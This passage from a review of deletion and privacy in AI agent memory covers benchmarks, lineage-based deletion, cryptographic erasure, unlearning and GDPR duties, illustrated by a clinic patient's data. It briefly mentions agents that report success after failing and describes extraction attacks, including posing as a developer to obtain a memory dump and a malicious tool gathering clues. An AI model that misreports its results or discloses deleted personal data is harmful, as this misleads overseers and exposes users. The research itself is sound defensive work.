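The filter stopped every write-back but had no effect on reconstruction, because the old summary still contained the code. It is also easy to evade, since changing a capital letter or adding a space prevents a match.

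In the first set, recall was higher with the filter than without it, probably because of a scoring problem rather than because the filter made the leak worse. The instructions told the model to put its answer in one field, but the scoring program read another. After the researchers corrected this, letting Qwen save the code raised recall from 64 of 76 cases to all 76 in the first set, and from 58 to 69 of 75 in the second. For the other two models, the effect was small and varied in direction.

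The same mismatch had completely hidden leaks by Mistral and Phi-3, which received official reconstruction scores of zero in a test where their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively. A company that checks its delete function automatically could likewise wrongly conclude that nothing leaks.

Closure deletion reduced all three outcomes to zero, but the benchmark made this easy because its lineage was complete and the summary was the only other place that held the code. The result confirms that the method works under those conditions, but provides little evidence about how it would perform in systems with gaps in their lineage.

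The summaries were also unrealistic because the software made them by joining the records word for word, which kept the deleted sentence in full. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how often a small model repeats a code it can read, not how often real summaries preserve secrets. The secrets were synthetic codes. Saleh and colleagues did not measure how often the agents would have revealed them without deletion. The model also received its entire memory in the main test, although recovery was still 66.5% and 59.5% when it received only the half most relevant to the question.

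### When a model writes the summary

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested summaries written by a model. The researchers added one canary to each of 50 long chat histories, a sentence giving a "private session token" such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. The memory system stored either the raw messages or a list of key facts that a model extracted from them. The researchers then tried to obtain the token by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who needed a memory dump.

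With raw messages, they extracted 83% of the canaries from Gemma 3 12B and 72% from GPT-4o-mini. With key facts, they extracted 20% and 26%, respectively, reductions of 76% and 64%. The agents' scores on questions about the user fell only slightly, from 59% to 56% and from 61% to 58%. A revised version of the paper, with 500 histories, reports a reduction in extraction of about 60% for both models.

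When the system stored only key facts from fairly short histories, retrieving more of them did not change extraction, because tokens that the summariser had left out were not in the memory. On a second dataset with 19 to 32 sessions per history, extraction from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as the agent retrieved more of them.

These results probably overstate how well summaries protect ordinary secrets, because a random token, like the canaries in the FederatedSkill test, is easy to leave out, while a list of key facts should include something like Adler's dialysis. The revised version also measured the agents' recall of different kinds of information. Gemma's recall of facts that can be paraphrased hardly changed, from about 44% with raw messages to 43% with summaries, but its recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 37% with key facts and to 32% with one-sentence summaries.

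To measure what survives deletion, the paper introduces the Forgetting Residue Score. After the deletion, the researchers repeat their attempts to obtain the canary and record whether it came from the raw records or from the summaries. For each of these levels *t*, FRS<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of canaries that they can still recover from it. The overall score is the worse of the two:

FRS<sub>worst</sub> = max(FRS<sub>raw</sub>, FRS<sub>summary</sub>).

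A score of zero means none of the attempts succeeded, though a different one might. The table shows scores from the first version of the paper, for tests in which the memory also contained key facts.

| What the system deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The canary in the raw records only | 20% | 22% |
| The same, then summarised the cleaned records again | 11% | 10% |
| The canary at every level | 0% | 0% |
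| The canary at every level, leaving a redaction mark | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the raw records worked no better than deleting nothing, which also left 20% of the canaries recoverable with GPT-4o-mini. Most of the canaries were unrecoverable even without the deletion because they had never reached the summaries, and those that had reached them were still there afterward.

Summarising again left some canaries in place because the system did not fully remove the old summaries before writing new ones. The revised version reports a score of zero for this method too. The difference suggests that it matters whether the old summaries are removed first, because writing a clean summary does not delete the data in the old one.

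### Clues that were never copies

All these tests looked for a secret in text that came from the original message. But as in the MemJoin cases, a secret can also be inferred from several records that never state it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (*MemCut*, 2026) designed 456 such secrets by hand and placed them in 15 conversations that GPT-6 wrote to their specifications. The conversations averaged 2,893 messages and covered one to three months.

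In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. The message that says so is easy to delete, but four other records show that the company hired the firm, who owns the firm, whom the owner is married to, and what job the owner's spouse has. Anyone who reads all four can work out the secret.

Zhang and colleagues define successful forgetting in terms of these combinations. Let *D* be the set of messages that state the secret, and let each *S* be a smallest possible combination of other messages from which it follows. Deleting a set of messages *X* makes the assistant forget the secret only if

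*D* ⊆ *X* and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*.

The deletion must include every message that states the secret and at least one message from every combination that implies it. Each secret had about 16 such combinations on average. Because the combinations share messages, deleting three well-chosen messages was usually enough to break them all, and no secret required more than five.

The researchers measured recovery in two ways, both with a multiple-choice question that the model could decline to answer. For native recovery, the assistant searched its memory as usual. For residual recovery, the researchers gave the same model every surviving record that came from the secret's clues or from the message that stated the secret. The table gives the range across five memory designs and four models.

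| What the researchers deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The message stating the secret and everything derived from it | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Also the ten messages that ranked highest in a search for the request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Instead of those ten, ten that a model chose from the top twenty | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The second row already includes closure deletion, which stopped every leak in AfterDeleteBench. Here it left at least 85% of the secrets recoverable, because the contract and the ownership record did not come from the message in which the user stated the secret. Most of the clues were older than that message, so even perfect lineage tracking would not connect them to it.

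The gap between the two columns also shows that a user can't check a deletion by asking the assistant about the secret, because the assistant's own search can miss secrets that are still recoverable. In the design that stored and searched single messages, that search missed 5–9% of the recoverable secrets before any deletion and 76–82% after the model-guided clean-up.

The clean-up failed mainly because its top twenty search results contained only about half of the clues. The search missed clues that hardly resembled the deletion request, such as a record of a dinner when the request was to forget a business contract. In a test on 144 of the secrets, deleting all twenty results instead of ten reduced recovery of the secrets after deletion by at most 6.5 percentage points. Letting the model choose ten results to delete from sixty reduced it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. Secrets that depended on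 a chain of people and companies were the hardest to remove, although they needed the fewest deletions.

Residual recovery is a demanding test because it gives the model the right handful of records out of thousands, which an ordinary user would not know to pick. Native recovery is closer to what an assistant would reveal in everyday use. But a malicious tool that chooses its own search topics, as in the SPORE attack, might collect some clues that the assistant's usual search misses.

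It is also unclear whether a request to forget should cover all these clues, because the company still needs its contract. In three of the memory systems, about 64% of the messages that the model selected for deletion were not clues, so deleting more widely would destroy much unrelated information. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much these deletions harmed the assistant's other work.

*MemLeak* (2026) measured leakage after deletion in memories that contain images. Tracking the sources of stored items reduced it from 48.7% to 12.0%. The rest came from images that the system had kept, such as a photograph that hints at a deleted fact. A second model then checked the remaining images for signs of the deleted facts. This reduced leakage to 2.0%, but the model flagged 21% of those images for removal.

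### Delete functions in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

On 5 October 2026, Google Research published *Open Problems and New Directions in Agent Privacy and Security*. According to The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026), the report uses the word "ghost" for information that persists after its original is gone. In its hypothetical example, an agent reads a user's email and saves a summary to long-term memory. The user deletes the email, but the salary or family details in the summary remain, and the agent could later send them to someone else. The newspaper's account mentions no measurements.

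Ohrimenko (2026) found similar failures in three real assistants in August 2026 (*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*). In ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, a user shared a fact and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. ChatGPT lets users delete a whole conversation or remove information from its memory summaries, but they cannot delete a single message. Removing a fact from the summaries does not necessarily remove it from the chat history, and OpenAI tells users that they may also have to delete the chat in which they mentioned it.

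Microsoft's Copilot had a similar failure. A user removed a fact from its "Saved memories", and Copilot said it would not retain the fact. It then mentioned the fact again because the original message was still in the chat history. The derived memory was deleted but its source survived, the reverse of what happened in AfterDeleteBench.

Google's Gemini lets users delete single messages. A user told it that they lived in Paris, asked about swimming and museums nearby, and then deleted every message that named the city. Gemini's remaining replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user later asked for help with a job application, Gemini gave Paris as their preferred location. The user was actually outside France, so Gemini could not have inferred the city from their physical location.

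Ohrimenko gives one worked example for each product, which shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The companies acknowledged the reports and may have changed the products since August.

*One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's help pages, a memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat it came from. Deleted chats can also survive on the user's own device. *Researchers develop a new forensic tool that can recover deleted AI chats* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes software from Georgia Tech that recovers them from locally run AI apps by examining the device rather than questioning the assistant.

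Outsiders have few figures for comparing products. The research institute Mila says in a press release on WebWire, *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, that developers mainly test memory systems for speed and accuracy and rarely measure how much control users have. Mila and Mozilla have released a testing tool that also covers privacy and user control.

Ohrimenko's tests show that asking a model to forget is not a substitute for deleting the data. She gave two small OpenAI models ten facts about each of 100 invented people and then asked them to remove one. Afterwards, gpt-4.1-nano still correctly answered 96% of questions about the facts they had been asked to remove, and gpt-5-nano answered 98.5%. On a second dataset, gpt-5-nano's score on such facts rose from 89% to 95% after the request, possibly because the request repeated them. The software deleted nothing in these tests,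 and the models still had the full conversation in their context.

The DeLLM system records which earlier messages the model read before writing each reply. When a user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply the model wrote after reading it, every reply based on those replies, and so on. If the model always read the previous exchange, deleting one message would delete the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages.

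With DeLLM, both models answered only 2.5% of questions about the removed facts, close to their 1.0% and 1.7% with no memory. They still answered every question about the other facts. Using 20 of the invented people and gpt-4.1-nano, Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with deleting all messages that resembled the request. To remove the unwanted facts as thoroughly, this method had to delete so much that correct answers about the facts the user wanted to keep fell to 25.8%.

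DeLLM tracks only what the model wrote, so it misses links between the user's own messages. If a user deletes "I live in Paris" but has also written that they usually run beside the Seine, the second message stays, as the clues in MemCut did. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system is about to delete and asking them to confirm. This would guard against deleting too much, but users would still have to notice the message about the Seine themselves.

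## Tracking what was derived from each record, so that deletion reaches it

DeLLM tracks the lineage of an assistant's replies. Agents that learn from their logs also need lineage for every summary, fact and skill. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the memory company Zep AI records this lineage in its commercial service, Zep Agent Skills. The service turns logs of finished tasks into skills and withdraws a skill when someone deletes a log the skill relies on.

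### From log to skill in Zep's pipeline

The agent's software records each attempt at a task as an ordered list of events, such as tool calls and their results, with the reported outcome. If an event contains material that only some users may read, Zep stores only a reference to that material, so the content can't enter a skill. An agent may report success after failing, so Zep builds new skills only from successes that a tool, an authorised person or an outside system has confirmed.

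A model then summarises the log and cites the event behind each claim. Ordinary code deletes any claim whose citation it can't match to a real event. The summary may keep names and other case details, because Zep uses it only to find relevant logs and checks the skill against the events.

Another model, the Reflector, proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, cites events for each claim, and replaces names and identifiers with placeholders. A scanner that combines fixed rules with a model searches the proposal for names, identifiers, passwords and private web addresses. Another model, the Curator, checks whether the cited events support each claim and compares the proposal with existing skills. Zep scans the finished text again before admitting it. By default no human reviews it, but customers can require this.

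One confirmed success is enough to create a skill. A skill based on one success is more likely to describe a single person or case, so Zep checks it more strictly and rejects any procedure that keeps an identifier from the source events.

Each deployed agent's logs and skills belong to a namespace, and the agent can read only the skills in that namespace. A person can publish a skill to another namespace within the same organisation or application if it passes that namespace's admission rules. In the clinic, everyone who used the scheduling agent would share its skills, so a namespace would keep Ruth Adler's details from other clinics but not from other staff who used the agent.

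When someone deletes a log or a single event, Zep immediately makes every skill that cites it unavailable. It then schedules a repair of those skills, and a background job removes the deleted content. Zep stores the citations in its database, not in the SKILL.md file that agents receive, so a copy of that file saved elsewhere has no link to its sources. Chalef and colleagues don't explain whether a deletion also withdraws copies published to other namespaces.

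They tested how well the skills worked, but not these privacy controls. Skills made from a strong model's logs raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on three benchmarks, with most of the gains on tasks the strong model had solved. The researchers also checked one set of skills for leaked benchmark answers and database identifiers, but not for personal data. They report no test of how many names the placeholders and scanners miss, whether the namespaces keep data separate, or whether anything remains after a deletion. Lin and colleagues therefore count Zep's privacy controls as "design evidence".

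The skills for a banking benchmark suggest what the scanners let through. They contained exact tool names ending in numbers that an agent could not have guessed. These names were harmless and the agent needed them, but a customer's discount code might pass the scanners for the same reason.

### Closure deletion in the clinic

A lineage graph links each log or artifact to whatever a system made from it. The closure of a deleted record is the record plus everything reachable by following those links forward. Deleting the whole closure stopped every leak in AfterDeleteBench, where the lineage was complete.

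Suppose the clinic has two logs, one of Adler's booking and one of a booking for a patient who works evenings. The agent has made four artifacts from them.

| Item | Made from | After the clinic deletes Adler's log |
|---|---|---|
| Adler's log | – | Deleted |
| The other patient's log | – | Kept |
| Summary of Adler's booking | Adler's log | Deleted |
| Fact: "Ruth Adler: no evening appointments" | The summary | Deleted |
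| Skill: "Ask about treatment and working hours first", with Adler's booking as an example | The summary and the other patient's log | Withdrawn, then rewritten from the other log |
| Message to patients asking about treatment and work | The skill | Withdrawn, then rewritten from the new skill |

The software starts at Adler's log and follows the link to the summary. From there it reaches the fact and the skill, and from the skill it reaches the message. It doesn't reach the other patient's log, because links only lead from a record to what was derived from it.

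Next, the software checks what each affected artifact was made from. The summary and the fact have no other source, so it deletes them. The skill also came from the other patient's log, so a model can write a new version from that log alone. The model's input must not include the old version, which contains Adler's name and illness. The new skill will probably contain only the instruction "Ask about working hours first", because the remaining log provides no reason to ask about treatment. The message has to wait until the new skill is ready.

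### Withdrawing artifacts before repairing them

Rebuilding takes time, and an agent could use the old skill while a model writes the new one. Zhao and colleagues' system, MemoRepair, therefore withdraws the whole closure before it repairs anything. It follows links that show one artifact contributed to another and ignores those that merely connect similar topics.

For each withdrawn artifact, MemoRepair then either reruns a calculation, has a model rewrite a summary or skill, adjusts a trained model, or leaves the artifact deleted. An artifact returns to service only if its new version passes a check and everything it depends on has also been repaired. In the clinic example, the message could not return before the skill it depended on.

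Repairs cost computing time, so MemoRepair doesn't attempt all of them. It gives each possible repair *i* a value *w<sub>i</sub>* and a cost *c<sub>i</sub>*, and chooses the set with the highest total of

*w<sub>i</sub>* − λ*c<sub>i</sub>*,

where λ sets how much weight to give the cost. It can't choose a repair without also choosing the repairs it depends on. A standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

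Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep's memory graph. After a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool, those systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected artifacts available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, but it is designed to withdraw everything in the lineage, and the researchers gave it complete lineage.

After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the artifacts it considered repairable in tool-use logs and 5.1% in long memory histories. Attempting every repair would have restored only slightly more (24.6% and 5.5%) and used over one and a half times the resources. In the memory histories, MemoRepair could not rebuild most artifacts because they needed the deleted record as input. After corrections, which supply a replacement record, it restored 45.1% in the tool-use logs and 33.1% in the memory histories. A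 company that adopts closure deletion should therefore expect to lose most of what its agents derived from a deleted record.

### Making every copy unreadable

Removing an artifact from an agent's memory doesn't necessarily erase it from the disk. The text may remain in unused parts of a database, in a search index or in last night's backup. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that Mem0's delete function even writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

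There can be many derived artifacts to find. In one test, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. When a small model wrote the memories, it copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly and recorded the topic of 22.

Their system, Linera, encrypts every record and every derived memory, and deletes by making keys impossible to calculate. Let *S* be the store's secret master key and *t* an item's public label. The key of an original record is

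*k* = *F*(*S*, *t*),

and the key of a memory derived from parents 1 to *m* is

*k* = *H*(*k*<sub>1</sub>, …, *k<sub>m</sub>*, *F*(*S*, *t*)),

where *F* and *H* are functions that nobody can feasibly run backwards. To forget a record, Linera replaces *S* with a new version that gives the same result for every label except that record's, for which it gives nothing. Cryptographers call this puncturing the key.

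In the clinic, the summary's key depends on the key of Adler's log, and the skill's key depends on the summary's. After one puncture, nobody can calculate any of the three keys. Every copy of the log, summary and skill becomes unreadable, including those in backups, without the software having to find them. The other patient's log stays readable, so a model can use it to write a new skill. The guarantee holds only if no attacker obtained the master key before the deletion and no backup includes the old master key.

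The researchers planted secrets in ten long conversations, had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memories, and then asked the system to forget the secrets. An attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none with Linera.

Linera has to know the parents of each memory. Ameur and colleagues count everything in the model's prompt as a parent, because any of it could have influenced the memory's text. Counting only the most similar items might miss one from which the model copied a detail. Zep's citations could also miss a source, because the Reflector may draw on a log without citing it. Deleting that log would then leave the skill available. Zep does record every log that the Reflector was given, so it could count all of them as parents of the skill.

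The broader rule destroys much more. If a memory has *f* original turns among its sources and users delete a random fraction *p* of all turns, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>.

When users delete 1% of turns, a memory based on 100 turns has a 37% chance of surviving, and one based on four turns has a 96% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions while also reading earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it extracted facts from one four-turn window at a time. In this test, the agent also answered questions better with the smaller windows. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving records restored the quality of the answers and took one model call for each affected session or window.

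No storage system can erase what the model's weights already contain, what somebody copied out before the deletion, or what other records also reveal.

### Too many links, and missing ones

Lin and colleagues ran their own deletion experiments on A-MEM, a memory system that can revise older notes when it adds a new one. They treated every note the model had read as a source of what it wrote next. They built 24 small memories from 12 invented histories. Each memory started with five records and contained a planted secret. After the deletion, they added five unrelated records and then questioned the agent.

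| What the researchers did | Memories that revealed the secret | Memories that still gave an unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted nothing | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Deleted only the source | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Deleted the closure, without rebuilding | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Built a new memory from logs without the secret | 0 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Three answers in the top row's last column failed an automatic check, so 21 is a minimum. Both of closure deletion's results are zero because it removed all five original records every time. It therefore protected the secret no better than wiping the memory would have.

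Deleting only the source looks much safer here than in AfterDeleteBench, but the result depended on the histories. In four longer histories, the secret survived source deletion every time, and closure deletion again erased the whole original memory. All the histories were synthetic and the samples were small, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The experiments still show that closure deletion can be useless without the rebuilding step.

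Rebuilding a skill requires the original logs. If the clinic deleted its logs every 30 days to limit what a thief could find, it could not rebuild an old skill to remove Adler's part.

The size of a memory did not reliably predict how much of it closure would erase. Among eight memories with 12 to 96 records, closure covered every record in six, 11 of 12 in another, and only 5 of 96 in the last. The order in which the researchers added the records and the position of the secret both varied, so the test can't separate their effects.

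Lineage records can also have gaps. Lin and colleagues removed half the links from these eight graphs, then searched from the secret for its recorded descendants. The search missed an average of 36.9% of them when the missing links were scattered at random and 79.0% when they formed one continuous gap. With a quarter of the links missing, the figures were 13.7% and 51.5%. After random losses, another route often leads to the same artifact, but a continuous gap can cut every route. A weekend-long logging failure could therefore hide more descendants than losing the same number of links at random over a year. The researchers did not question an agent in this test, and many of the missed notes may not have contained the secret.

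A deleted fact can also return from outside the memory. In one history, the researchers resubmitted the deleted source after ten updates, and the agent could then reveal the secret again. Closure deletion could not prevent this, but checking a list of withdrawn sources before each write did. A list that recognises sources by their identifiers would presumably miss the same fact if someone typed it in again.

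### Revoked entries that still guide the agent

Some memory systems keep a withdrawn entry and mark it as invalid, so that auditors can see what the agent previously treated as true. Such a marker, often called a tombstone, works only if the software acts on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with company rules that had been replaced. In one scenario, an old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, but the new rule forbade this.

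No system enforced the revocation in every case. Some never recorded it, some recorded it but hid the marker from the application, and some showed the marker but still returned the old rule. Two systems, one in a non-default configuration, returned both rules and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each entry when the agent reads it and withholds revoked ones. This wasn't always enough, because agents had sometimes written new memories based on a revoked rule, and these continued to affect their decisions. For example, an agent might have noted that it approved last week's release after one review, and later treat the note as a precedent. A guard that checks only for the revoked rule would let that note through.

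These experiments used outdated rules rather than private facts, and they tested agents' behavior rather than whether the text was gone, but the same weakness would matter for privacy. If the system put a tombstone on "Ruth Adler has dialysis" without following the links from that entry, the agent could still use a summary that repeats it.

### Weights have no separate part to delete

Lineage can show that a developer trained a model on Adler's log, but not which weights to delete, because training adjusts many weights and other logs also shape each one. Retraining without the log would remove its influence but is usually too expensive. To reduce the cost, some developers divide the training data into sets and train a separate part of the system on each, so that they need to retrain only the part that used the deleted record.

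A fine-tuned model may memorise more than the text it learns to produce. In fine-tuning, each example has an input and a target answer. For Adler's booking, the input might include her file and the answer might be just "Tuesday, 10:15". *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can extract personal details that appear only in the inputs. It also compares several protections, including differential privacy during training and methods for removing facts from a trained model. Lin and colleagues conclude from this work that an audit must look for facts that were never part of a target answer.

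Such an audit has to distinguish details the model memorised from those it reads in the prompt or guesses. *TRAP* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which the researchers remove the source document from the prompt and leave only the instruction and the beginning of the answer, so the model can't copy the missing detail. They also train a separate model on each half of the data and test it on the other half, to measure how often a model can guess details it hasn't seen.

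When a fact is in both a model's weights and its memory, removing it from only one may fail. The model can produce the fact from its weights and save it to memory again, or read it in memory and pass it into later training. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. Its method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), cleans the memory before the weights, so that the model can't relearn the fact from memory while the weights are being cleaned.

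SBU adds the deleted records to a blocklist, and memory search must skip anything on it. It then follows the lineage and removes artifacts that have no other source. It keeps shared artifacts in storage but either marks them as outdated or lowers their source count. The clinic's skill also came from another patient's log, so its old text, including Adler's example, could remain in storage.

SBU then trains the model to minimise

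*L* = *L*<sub>keep</sub> + λ*L*<sub>forget</sub>.

The first term rises when the model makes mistakes on data it should retain. The second rises when its answers about the deleted data differ from those of an untrained model with random weights. The constant λ balances the two terms. The aim is to make the model uncertain about the deleted data instead of confidently wrong.

In tests on medical questions, the share of searches that found deleted records fell from 100% to 0%. The questions came from public datasets, including medical entrance exams, and not from one patient's history. A working blocklist would produce this drop by itself, so the drop is weak evidence about what remains in the weights. Uncertain answers also don't prove that the fact has gone from the weights, since a different prompt or further training might bring it back. Lin and colleagues also cite evidence that someone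 who can query the model before and after such a removal can more easily tell which records were in its training data.

An agent can also recover a deleted fact through its tools. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses invented authors to test all three routes: the weights, the memory and the tools. The paper reports a gap between making a model forget and making the whole agent forget. In the clinic, an agent with no remaining record of Adler's dialysis would learn of it again the next time it opened her file.

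## What data protection law requires for agent logs and memories

The GDPR limits what a company may record about people, how it may use the records and how long it may keep them. It applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether in a log, a summary or a skill. ChatGPT users relied on the same law to obtain the histories that Dash and colleagues studied.

If Ruth Adler's clinic is in the EU, it is the controller of her data, because it decides why and how to use the data. A company that runs the agent on the clinic's instructions is a processor. Adler's dialysis counts as health data, which Article 9 forbids using unless an exception applies. Providing health care is one of the exceptions, so the clinic may record her dialysis and consider it when booking.

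### Five duties applied to a log, a summary and a skill

The GDPR has no rules specifically for agents. The table applies five of the GDPR's general duties to the log of Adler's booking, the summary made from it, and a skill that the clinic gives to a partner clinic. A regulator might interpret some of these duties more strictly.

| Duty | Log | Summary | Shared skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | Use it to book her appointment and to find faults in the agent | Use it for her later bookings | Justify the new purpose separately, since helping another clinic is not part of her care |
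| Minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | Record that the agent opened her file, without copying the file | "Daytime appointments only" | No names, real examples or details that fit one patient |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Delete after a short fixed period | Delete when she no longer needs the restriction or leaves the clinic | No limit if it is anonymous, otherwise a fixed period |
| Protection by design, Article 25 | Restrict who can read it | Keep it apart from other patients' memories | Check it before release and record its sources |
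| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete it | Delete it, or rewrite it without her data | Rewrite it and tell the partner clinic |

A company may reuse personal data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the person. Improving the clinic's own bookings is close to the original purpose, but improving another clinic's is not. The clinic would also need an exception under Article 9 for the new use.

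Removing Adler's details while making the skill does not avoid these requirements. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats anonymisation as a use of personal data that needs a legal basis. The basis for the earlier processing normally covers anonymisation that is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes, but making a skill for another clinic serves a new purpose. Adler's clinic therefore needs a legal basis for letting a model read her log to make the skill, even if the skill contains nothing about her.

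*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), applies data minimisation to agents' memories. It tells companies to consider whether an agent needs past customers' data for future tasks, and whether they have a legal basis for processing that data each time the agent runs. It also applies minimisation to each step of a task. For example, an agent needs the recipient's name to send an email but not to check its grammar, and it does not have to analyse the text when sending it.

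Logs need similar limits. If a company uses one model for several jobs, the model's log can collect data about people from all of them. The AEPD recommends that such a shared component record only where each request came from and what type it was. The company can then keep any content it needs in a separate log for each purpose.

The GDPR lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires, and sets no fixed time limit. If an agent rewrites its summaries every week, each file gets a new date, but the rewriting doesn't give the company a new reason to keep the personal data in it.

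Article 25 applies when a company chooses a system as well as when it uses one, so a clinic that buys an agent without a working delete function may already have broken the rule. According to the AEPD's guide, people must be able to exercise their rights over both memories and logs, including the rights to see, correct and erase their data. The guide recommends dividing memory by purpose, case and user, and letting users switch it off. It distinguishes switching memory off from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored, and Ohrimenko's tests of three assistants illustrated the difference. The guide also recommends lineage records, but warns that detailed logs can turn into surveillance of the employees who use the agent.

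Adler can ask for erasure if, for example, the clinic no longer needs the data or used them unlawfully. The clinic normally has a month to respond. It can refuse to erase her medical file if national law requires it to keep one, but that reason is unlikely to cover an extra copy in the agent's memory. The summary names her, so it is personal data and her request covers it, even without a special rule for data derived from logs. Erasure is hard in practice because deleting a log often leaves the summary behind, and the clinic can only erase the copies it can find.

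### When a skill still counts as personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so the clinic's duties for the skill depend on whether anyone can connect it to Adler. Under the EDPB's draft, data are personal if they relate to someone whom the holder could identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero.

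Data can safely be treated as anonymous if they contain no combination of details unique to one person, nobody can link them to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about someone from them. Data that fail any of these three criteria may still be anonymous, but showing this requires further analysis.

A skill folder with the worked example "R. Adler, dialysis" clearly contains personal data. Under the draft, a collection that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal unless the holder treats the parts separately, so this one example can bring the whole folder under the GDPR. The rule "dialysis patients with Tuesday physiotherapy need mornings" fails the first criterion if Adler is the only patient it fits.

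"Ask about dialysis before offering an evening slot" is a harder case. Suppose Adler's employer reads the skill, knows that she attends this clinic and always goes in the morning, and concludes that she has dialysis. The draft suggests tracing how the reader reached the conclusion or, if that is impossible, regenerating the data without the person's record, which here means regenerating the skill without Adler's log. If the dialysis rule disappears and the employer can no longer reach the conclusion, the inference depended on her record. If the rule remains because other patients' logs also support it, the employer has only applied a general pattern to her.

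Saleh and colleagues made a similar comparison when they questioned agents that had never seen the secret. A model may write a different skill each time, so the clinic would have to repeat the process several times with and without her log before drawing a conclusion.

Whether a skill is anonymous can also depend on which organisation holds it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, and the question is whether the institute itself could identify anyone. Similarly, a skill might be anonymous for the partner clinic but not for the original clinic, which still has the logs and a lineage record showing whose booking led to the rule. The lineage record is kept to make deletion possible, but it can also help to keep the skill subject to the GDPR.

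A processor has to treat data as personal if the controller can identify the person it describes. If the clinic replaces Adler's name with PERSON_1 before sending a memory to its cloud provider, as MemPrivacy does, the provider may be unable to identify her. But the clinic still can, so the memory remains personal data for both of them.

Sharing can also make a skill personal data again. If the partner clinic is reasonably likely to pass the skill to someone who may be able to identify Adler, the draft treats the skill as personal data for that transfer, both for the recipient and, indirectly, for the clinic. A contract forbidding the clinic to share the skill helps, but does not count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends repeating the assessment periodically.

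These guidelines may change after the public consultation that began in July 2026. The GDPR may change too. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement over the content of proposed amendments had delayed a vote due on 29 June.

### What an opinion on trained models implies for skills

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers models trained on personal data. It would apply directly if the clinic fine-tuned a model on its logs, but it does not cover skills or memory files. It also leaves out health data and the compatibility of purposes, the two issues that matter most for Adler.

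Under the opinion, a trained model is not necessarily anonymous just because it contains numbers instead of readable records. It counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, deliberately or not, are both insignificant.

This reasoning applies even more clearly to a skill, which is readable text, so direct extraction only requires opening the folder. The second part of the test is more useful because it suggests that the clinic should also question an agent that uses the skill. In AntiSkillBench, such agents sometimes correctly answered questions about traits that the skill's text did not appear to cover.

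A low average leakage rate, such as the one for FederatedSkill's patches, does not show that the requirement to protect every person is met, because one patient could account for several of the leaks. The EDPB adds that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Finding none of six planted secrets in FederatedSkill's patches would therefore not prove that the patches were anonymous.

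Models designed to provide personal data cannot be anonymous. The opinion's examples are a model fine-tuned to mimic someone's voice and a model built to answer questions about people in its training data. By analogy, a persona skill that imitates the receptionist Carol Webb would be personal data even without her name, and so would a memory store built to recall facts about patients.

Other parts of the opinion apply less well to memories and skills stored as text. Its recommended safeguards include training methods that reduce memorisation, which have no direct equivalent for a text file. It also expects regulators to evaluate almost every model thoroughly, because someone may be able to extract or infer personal data from it. A person can read all of a two-page skill, so the clinic may need less testing to determine reliably whether it reveals personal data. Nobody can check thousands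 of memories this way, however.

The clinic must document its assessment. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that a model is anonymous, it can find that the company has failed to demonstrate compliance. If a company developed a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase some or all of the training data, or the model itself.

### Responsibility after the skill is passed on

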